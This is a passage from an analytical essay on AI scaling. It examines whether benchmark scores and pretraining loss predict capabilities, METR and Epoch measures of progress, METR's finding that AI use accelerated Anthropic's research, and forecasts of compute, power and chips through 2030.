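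Some of this irregularity probably comes from studying too few models, or models that are too similar. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, in one project because its models had nearly the same loss. They did find a trend in the other project, whose models had a wider range of losses. All their data came from these two projects, and they allow that better methods might overcome the problem. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) argues that a simple formula can predict benchmark accuracy directly from training compute. Both findings can be right if predictability depends on the task and on how carefully the developer keeps other conditions the same.

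*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used results from the early part of a training run to forecast accuracy about 18 times further on, and the error depended heavily on the choice of predictor. Forecasts based on loss or compute had a typical error of almost 6 percentage points, while a measure built from expert solutions to the task reduced this to 2.4. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, the error fell from 9.4 points with loss to 0.3 with the new measure. The curves for both predictors had fitted the early results well, so a good fit to past data did not guarantee a good forecast. On BoolQ, however, compute gave slightly better forecasts than the new measure.

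In the largest recent test, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score a developer could reasonably hope to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, they plotted this score against compute as a curve, drawn so that 98% of models fell below it. They then checked whether the same share of models released in the following months also fell below the curve. On four of the six benchmarks, the share stayed within two percentage points of 98%.

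An error of two points is larger than it sounds, because it means that 4% of new models might beat the supposed limit instead of 2%. A flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points on average across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curves. The researchers also compared old and new models only over the range of compute that both covered, so they did not test whether the curves could predict larger models.

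Competition mathematics was an exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the period. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the gain may have come from training small models on more text, but the best mathematics scores kept rising even at the same compute, and a forecast based only on compute would have missed that part of the improvement.

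### Diminishing returns depend on the measure

Shukla's claim that scaling has hit a wall also rests on MMLU-Pro. His curve reaches 90% at 10²⁵ FLOP and 95% at 5.6 × 10²⁵, and he concludes that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only one or two percentage points. Elsewhere in the essay, he puts the gain per tenfold increase at 12 points at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷. The 3-point gain is inconsistent with his curve, which has already reached 95% by 10²⁶ FLOP and levels off near there.

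The curve is based on two models, which is too few to test its shape. One is Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Shukla puts its training compute at about 10²⁴ FLOP, but its size and training data imply about 6.3 × 10²⁴. The other is a Claude model, and he gives no source for its compute.

Scores from newer models are weak evidence either way. A score of 93% would fit his curve, but it would equally fit the view that models are still improving and MMLU-Pro has few questions left for them to get wrong. Checking the slope would also require the training compute of the best models, which their developers mostly keep secret. Among the open models that Zhang's team studied, larger ones still had a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, but the best attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP was 56%, which is too far below the supposed wall to confirm or refute it.

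Models with similar scores on one test can have very different scores on another. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collects published results for 34 models up to March 2026. The top five scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, were within 1.3 percentage points of one another. The same five models' scores on a test of graduate-level science differed by up to 9.1 points.

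In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) explain why the choice of measure matters by comparing two hypothetical developers, a rich one that spends more on compute every year and a poor one with a fixed budget. Chips and methods improve for both, so the poor developer's models also get better, but more slowly. The gap between them eventually closes if the measure has a maximum, as a test score does, because both developers approach it. Without a maximum, the gap can last forever or keep growing.

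In chess, whether the returns from more computing power have run out depends on which opponents the buyer cares about. A program on a cheap smartphone can now beat any human champion, so a better program has almost nothing left to gain against humans, but it may still beat other programs.

The same applies to a test with a top score of 100%. Fogelson and colleagues calculate from Hoffmann's constants that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times the training compute. Going from 90% to 95% correct and going from 98% to 99% would then each take about 90 times the compute, though the second gain is only one point. That point may be worth little to someone who has to check every answer by hand, but someone who wants to leave a model working alone will value it much more, because a lower error rate lets the model work longer before it fails.

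### Small errors over long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive how much longer. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ, the same arithmetic as for the five-token sum. To find the length of task that the model completes half the time, set *p*ⁿ = 0.5 and solve for *n*:

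n = ln 0.5 / ln p

With *p* = 0.99, this gives 69 steps, and with *p* = 0.999 it gives 693. A short test would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, but the model could complete tasks ten times as long.

The table combines this formula with the estimate that halving the error rate takes 90 times as much compute. It starts from an imaginary model that gets 90% of single steps right.

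| Compute, relative to the start | Single steps correct | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 6.6 steps |
| 10 | 93.0% | 9.5 steps |
| 100 | 95.1% | 13.7 steps |
| 1,000 | 96.5% | 19.7 steps |

The gains in the middle column shrink from about 3 points to 2 and then 1.5, which looks like the start of a plateau. In the right-hand column, task length grows by about 44% with every tenfold increase in compute, with no sign of slowing. Shukla's "one or two points" and steady growth in task length could therefore describe the same progress.

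A 44 per cent increase in task length is still a small gain for ten times the compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein's team estimates, task lengths would grow about 1.4-fold a year. Yet the evaluation organisation METR, whose measurements Sinha and colleagues cite, had found that task lengths doubled every seven months, which means they more than tripled each year. Most of that growth must have come from something the calculation leaves out, such as reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. The formula shows how small gains can add up to large ones, but it did not predict how fast task lengths grew.

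Calculating how long a task a model can complete from its per-step accuracy assumes that errors are independent with a constant rate, and that the model never corrects them. To see what happens in practice, Sinha's team gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet among models that answered without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken 69 steps to fall that far.

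The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because earlier mistakes led to later ones. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier steps, models made more errors later, and larger models were no less prone to this. Reasoning models mostly did not have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one go, and Claude Sonnet 4, the next best, managed 432. The formula therefore overestimates the performance of models whose mistakes lead to further mistakes, and underestimates that of models that notice and correct their mistakes.

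An error rate that scaling cannot reduce would matter even more. If a model always got at least one step in a thousand wrong, and could not correct itself, it would fail more than half the time on tasks longer than 693 steps, however much compute its developer used. Fogelson's calculation treats the irreducible part of the loss as negligible, and so assumes that task length has no upper limit. Whether real tasks have such a minimum error rate is an open question, and short tests are a poor way to answer it. On a 500-question test, models that are right 99.9% and 99.95% of the time would both usually get full marks, but the second could complete tasks about twice as long with the same success rate.

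### Overall progress and particular abilities

A developer that keeps its methods fixed can forecast loss well, and average performance across many tests reasonably well, because a model's unusual strengths and weaknesses partly cancel out in the average. When Zhang's team broke their benchmark scores into three underlying components, only the most important one rose clearly with compute. More compute makes a model better in general, but its score on any one test also depends on its developer's other choices.

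Forecasts for a single test are therefore much less precise. Amin fitted a line that predicts a model's science score from its programming score. The physical analogies he builds on this line are speculative, but the line itself is ordinary statistics. A model that solves 75% of the programming problems should get about 85% of the science questions right, give or take 16 points, a range of 69% to 100%.

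Pretraining loss predicts a model's abilities better within one company than between companies. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities even when their size and design differ, as long as they were trained on the same data. A developer can therefore use its past models to estimate which abilities a given loss is likely to bring, as OpenAI has done. But if several companies agreed to stop at the same loss, their models might differ considerably in ability, because each company trains on its own mixture of text.

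Developers find it hardest to predict when a particular new ability will appear, because they have no trend to extrapolate until some model shows the ability at least faintly. They can look for partial success on smaller parts of the task, but they will not know whether they chose the right parts until they have trained and tested the larger model.

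## The record of released models

Developers cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, but outsiders can test it once it is released. Test results since 2023 show no plateau. It is much harder to determine from them why models improved, because developers were adding compute, changing their methods and using AI in their own research at the same time.

### Measures of progress

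A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, since early models get almost everything wrong and later ones almost everything right. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The index connects old tests with new ones through models that have scores on both. Fogelson and colleagues explain that it rests on item response theory, a statistical method that infers a hidden capability from test scores. In its usual form, the expected score is

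score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model with c equal to d scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. The zero point and units are arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 20% more capable than one at 125, but we can still measure whether the highest capability score is rising faster or slower than before.

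Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its later page on GPT-6 Astra give capability scores of about 126 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 142 for o1 (December 2024), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the increase was about 16 points a year.

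METR has skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses the time they take as a measure of difficulty. For each model, it then fits a curve of success rate against human working time and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original tasks, which ranged from single steps of programming work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds to research problems designed to take an expert eight hours.

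METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction two months later lowered the recent values by up to a fifth. A model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR first measured Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so someone who needs reliable work would have seen little progress in that release.

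METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months. Its January revision put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would mean about 17-fold growth a year. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are closer to four months, or eightfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, forecast that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of compute spending and could no longer expand so cheaply.

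METR's tasks have become too easy to test that forecast. In May 2026 METR estimated "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. When only a few are left, one lucky result can move the estimate by hours. The upper end of the margin of error for Opus 4.5 was already above 20 hours. Above 16 hours, METR's chart could not show either a plateau or an acceleration.

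A model reached a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 within six months of the test's launch. The test places a model in an unfamiliar game without instructions and checks whether it can work out the rules and the goal. People solve nearly all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard setup and 99.9% under another. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the second setup let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the standard one deleted it after every move. The test is therefore either almost fully solved or only about two-thirds solved, depending on how much memory one thinks a fair test should allow.

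The rise from 0.5% to 30% to 63% may not be a sudden takeoff. In the formula above, a(c − d) equals the logarithm of score / (1 − score), which rose from −5.3 to −0.8 to 0.5, or roughly one unit a month throughout. A given gain in capability changes a test score most when the score is in the middle of its range. The older ARC-AGI-2 was in that middle range in December 2025, when one release raised the best score from 45.1% to 54.2%, according to company figures collected in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025).

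Progress can also mean lower costs. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra, its frontier model of November 2026, beats GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of multistep professional work at less than a third of the cost. A chart of top scores would show the higher score but not the drop in cost.

### OpenAI's loss figures

These measures all concern finished products. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by Pachocki that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, reports the loss of the underlying base models from GPT-3.5 onward. Pachocki argues that loss is the best single guide to progress because it has stayed informative while benchmarks have been replaced. Testing GPT-2 on today's benchmarks would be pointless, and GPT-4 had already mastered most of the tests from GPT-2's time.

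He matches levels of loss with the abilities that appeared at each. GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. GPT-3.5, at a loss of 0.99, could converse fluently, and GPT-4, at 0.91, could produce useful chains of thought. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

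OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year before answers abruptly began to arrive. According to The Free Press Journal, Pachocki recalls that after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. If the loss uses natural logarithms, that model assigned the right token a typical probability of 47%, compared with 40% for GPT-4.

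Pachocki admits that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which level. The list therefore describes results already seen. Loss fell over these years while nearly every ability improved, so one can pair any ability with the loss at which it appeared. Such a pairing doesn't show that another company's model would gain the same ability at the same loss, or that OpenAI's next model will gain any particular ability.

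The loss curve is surprisingly uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Apart from GPT-4.5, it then hardly changed for almost three years, and GPT-5.2 in December 2025 was still close to GPT-4. Loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and fell steeply during 2026. It dropped by 0.14 in roughly a year, from about 0.9 to 0.76, which is nearly twice the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In a footnote to his post, Pachocki attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. He thinks AI could set off a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

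### Reasons to doubt the curve

OpenAI's models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the long flat stretch in loss makes it hard to treat loss as a measure of intelligence. Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reinforcement learning and the move to reasoning models. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar point in his reply to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but says it does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. The table compares loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, using Kaplan's figures as reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

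| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest capability. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet hardly differed in loss, but their AECI rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140.

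A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens could also have distorted the curve. GPT-4o used a newer scheme than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a passage takes 250 tokens under the old scheme and 230 under the new one. A model that predicts the passage equally well makes the same total error either way, but its error per token is 9% higher under the new scheme. That would raise a loss of 0.91 to 0.99 and cancel the entire gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, part of the flat stretch may hide real improvement. Tokenization would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its scheme again.

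Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a little test data. The data also come from OpenAI's own code, so a newer model may have trained on later code that OpenAI's programmers copied or adapted from the test snapshot. It would then predict the snapshot better without being better at anything else. Nobody outside OpenAI can rule this out, because the code is private.

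Anthropic's loss curve partly supports OpenAI's. Kaplan published losses going back to the first Claude of 2023, and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out three unreleased models at the end of the chart, from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher AECI than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) repeats Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared. Even so, Anthropic used different test data and also reports a fall in late 2026, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's fall is purely an accident of its test set, although each company evaluated its own models.

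### The wall of 2024 and 2025

At the end of 2024, many people in the industry believed that scaling had reached its limits. Fast Company's *How OpenAI’s Jerry Tworek found a new way forward* reported that new training data had become scarce and further scaling very expensive. It also reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the people most responsible for its bet on scale, was among the researchers who thought that making models bigger no longer brought the returns it once had. Jerry Tworek, who led the work on o1, told the magazine that developers could scale several different things.

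OpenAI's later figures largely support Sutskever's narrow claim about pretraining, since the company's pretraining loss barely improved from 2023 to late 2025. Capability kept rising, contrary to what some people had inferred, and o1 and o3 gained 15.5 and 22 AECI points over GPT-4o without any real change in loss. The difficulty with pretraining also ended, at least at OpenAI, where the loss later fell well below 0.9. Pachocki's footnote credits both research and compute, so the episode may have been partly a plateau in the strict sense, which ended when researchers found better methods, and partly an input stall, which ended when OpenAI had more chips and better data.

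GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, had a loss nearly 4% lower than GPT-4's and scored 10 AECI points above GPT-4o, although it seemed to confirm that bigger models were disappointing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that GPT-4.5 increased pretraining compute by another factor of ten and that OpenAI then quietly retired it. For a tenfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's size, Hoffmann's formula predicts a fall in loss of about 4%, and the corrected version predicts about 2.5%. The comparison is rough, because those formulas describe different text and OpenAI's methods had also changed, but GPT-4.5 shows no sign of having fallen short of the scaling law.

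GPT-4.5 was too expensive compared with the alternative. By the time it appeared, o1 had already shown that reinforcement learning on a smaller base model could do better on difficult problems. A developer with limited chips would sensibly move them to the method that gained more per dollar, even though scaling up pretraining still worked. To outsiders, this shift looked much the same as if the gains from pretraining had stopped.

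This also explains GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months all of OpenAI's gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. The loss figures, published later, fit this account well. SemiAnalysis adds that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google made significant gains from larger pretraining runs over the same period.

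Opinions on GPT-5 differed sharply. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence." Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* described the release as uneventful, because an essay on the future of AI drafted beforehand had needed no changes to its points. Both reactions are understandable. GPT-5 scored 8 points higher on Epoch's index than o1 had eight months earlier, which was slightly less than the usual pace. But its time horizon of 214 minutes was more than three times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released half a year earlier. People who asked ChatGPT short questions had less chance to notice that improvement than people who gave it programming work that would take hours.

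A critic in 2024 could therefore have been right about data, cost and OpenAI's next large model but still badly wrong about the following two years, because they treated the returns from one stage of training as the returns from AI research as a whole.

### What the record says about causes

Fogelson and colleagues cite research in which a general capability score, derived the same way as Epoch's, correlates strongly with the logarithm of training compute. As compute grew, training methods also improved, and the use of reinforcement learning and of AI in research increased. Any two steadily rising quantities will correlate, so the correlation does not by itself establish that compute produced the capability.

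When compute grows and methods improve at constant rates, a series of capability scores, however long, can't show how much each contributed. Suppose that compute grows fourfold a year, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and capability rises by 15 points a year. Effective compute, the product of the two gains, then grows twelvefold a year. If each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points, physical compute accounts for about 8 of the 15 points and methods for about 7. But the scores would be the same if compute contributed all 15 points and methods none, or the reverse. Separating the two contributions requires cases in which one changed without the other.

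The OpenAI models in the table come close to such cases. GPT-4.5 is mainly a test of more pretraining, and it gained 10 points over GPT-4o. o1 has nearly the same base model as GPT-4o, and it gained more over GPT-4o than GPT-4.5 did. This is good evidence that pretraining compute isn't the only thing that matters. It doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because OpenAI also used compute for o1's reinforcement learning and lets the model use more of it for every answer.

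Anthropic's figures on training compute are more informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them considerably less. These included models that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he attributes much of the recent gain to better algorithms. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish said only "most", so the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. It is therefore not yet clear whether Anthropic reached its best results without a larger run.

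Anthropic expresses its algorithmic progress as compute multipliers. A multiplier of 4 means that the company can train an equally good model with a quarter of the compute, and a further multiplier of 3 brings the total to 12. A slide attributed to its investor presentation shows the multiplier for pretraining on code from July 2024 to October 2026. The line curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who said he had left Anthropic in September, read the curve as proof that algorithmic progress is speeding up, and argued that the company could already retrain Mythos with a fraction of the original compute.

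The slide is weak evidence. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) notes that the slide's vertical axis has no numbers and that a footnote describes the points as internal approximations for illustration only. Omar Khattab of MIT said this leaves the chart without content, while a former Anthropic employee dismissed the footnote as ordinary legal language. One website could not independently confirm where the slide came from. If it is genuine, it shows that the rate rose, but not whether methods improved fivefold or a hundredfold.

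### AI-assisted research at Anthropic

If AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, capability could accelerate even if compute grows no faster. The best evidence on this is METR's report of 5 November 2026, which followed 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes it at length. METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute and staff numbers. They also interviewed about 15 key employees.

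They found that the AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration in progress. Anthropic was still using more compute each year, and that growth presumably kept contributing to progress as it had before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but in METR's view could not explain why it lasted.

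METR's best guess is that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have reached only about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. AI mostly assisted human researchers and rarely made important contributions on its own, though METR saw signs that this would change soon.

Researchers' own answers are hard to use as a check on such an estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. A programmer who finishes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the experiment to run. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey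 with coarse questions, and for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially long before it could do all of the research itself.

Anthropic's own estimates were lower. The company had set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of its research progress, and its August risk report stated that its models had not reached it. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, without claiming a doubling, and a later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 all fall within METR's margin of error, so they hardly conflict. These figures matter because Anthropic attached security and monitoring commitments to a doubling, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks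 the company has already reached it.

METR names several weaknesses in its calculation. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary rate look like an acceleration. A separate problem is that progress on Epoch's index had already sped up by about 90% in 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning, and before AI could do much research. A near-doubling of the rate of progress is therefore not by itself a sign that AI is improving AI. The case for that explanation depends on the other evidence METR saw.

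Anthropic removed most of that evidence from the public version. McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, and it is also convenient for a company with trade secrets. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the 80% figure and for its finding that no shortage of compute, data or new ideas seemed likely to block progress over the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in that finding.

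Released models alone don't show the doubling clearly. Epoch's index rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, close to its trend since 2024. The index covers all developers, so Anthropic could have sped up even if the frontier as a whole did not. But Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the old pace. The evidence for a faster pace depends on unreleased models, and outside testers will be able to check it only if Anthropic releases them.

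## Forecasts of compute, data, power and money

METR found that no shortage was likely to hold Anthropic back, but this finding covers one company for 12 months. To judge whether the industry could keep scaling until 2030, forecasters estimate how much computing power, electricity, text and money developers would need, and compare this with what suppliers and investors could provide. Whether larger models still perform better is a separate question.

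### Growth in compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The world's supply of AI chips grows more slowly. The computing power added each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

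Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply for a while, because developers can run them for longer, move chips to them from other work, or buy a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. If they started at 25% and their use grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on compute has, while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would need every AI chip in the world after about three years. Growth in the largest runs must eventually slow to the rate at which the chip supply grows, unless that rate rises. Raising it would take what Epoch AI calls dramatic economic changes, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

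### Epoch's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated the limit on scaling. The largest training runs at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch put growth at fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, exceeding GPT-4's compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. For each of four constraints, the researchers estimated the supply in 2030 and the largest run it would allow. For power and chips, they also estimated how much of the supply one developer could obtain. Chip numbers in the table are in H100 equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was standard at the time.

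| Constraint | Available for one run by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | at most about nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

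Delays matter because a training program updates the weights many times in sequence, and each update has to wait for signals to pass through every layer of the network and between chips. Buying more chips doesn't shorten that wait. But the other constraints would limit training long before this one. Epoch expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, but did not try to settle whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars the chips would cost.

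On that trend, the largest run should have reached about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 and 8 × 10²⁶ in mid-2026. Grok 4 was well above the trend, but no publicly known run since then has kept up with it. Developers disclose little, so larger runs may exist. Developers may also have chosen smaller runs, as Anthropic did for most of its 2026 models. The size of the largest run is therefore a poor test of whether inputs have run short, and checking the supply of each input is more useful.

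### Electric power

Epoch's calculation starts from the largest Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, so all of them together need about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these divide the power needed by 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1's training, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

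Epoch's central estimate was that American data centres would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 30 of those available for AI. A developer with a third of this, using 80% of its share for one training run, would have about 8 gigawatts, a thin margin over the 6 required. The 80% now looks generous, because Epoch later estimated that AI power demand is split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. If the developer could spare only a third of its share, it would have 3.3 gigawatts, a little over half of what the run needs.

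Delays are a bigger obstacle to expanding the power supply than cost, so money alone would not remove this limit. Epoch calculated that even if developers had to pay for new power stations themselves, power would cost only about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. But while gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, transmission lines take about ten, and new American power plants were waiting five years on average for a grid connection.

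Construction has nevertheless gone faster than the study's forecast required. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that since mid-2024 the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months. The largest sites are now at about one gigawatt, the bottom of the range that Epoch gave for 2030, and at this pace one would reach five gigawatts in about two years. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled even faster, every seven months. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt has improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year, compared with the 1.28 assumed for chips in the 2024 study. Developers might have built even more if electricity had been easier to get, but power shortages have not yet stopped the trend.

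### Chips and memory

The study forecast that each year manufacturers would produce 30% to 100% more AI processors and each processor would be 44% faster. Together, these rates would increase new computing power 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year. The observed 2.5-fold growth is in the upper half of that range.

Epoch estimated the world's total stock of AI chips at 1.5 to 3.5 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the stock had passed 15 million two years later. The 2030 run would require a worldwide stock of roughly 100 million, assuming one developer could get a fifth of it. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach that number in early 2028.

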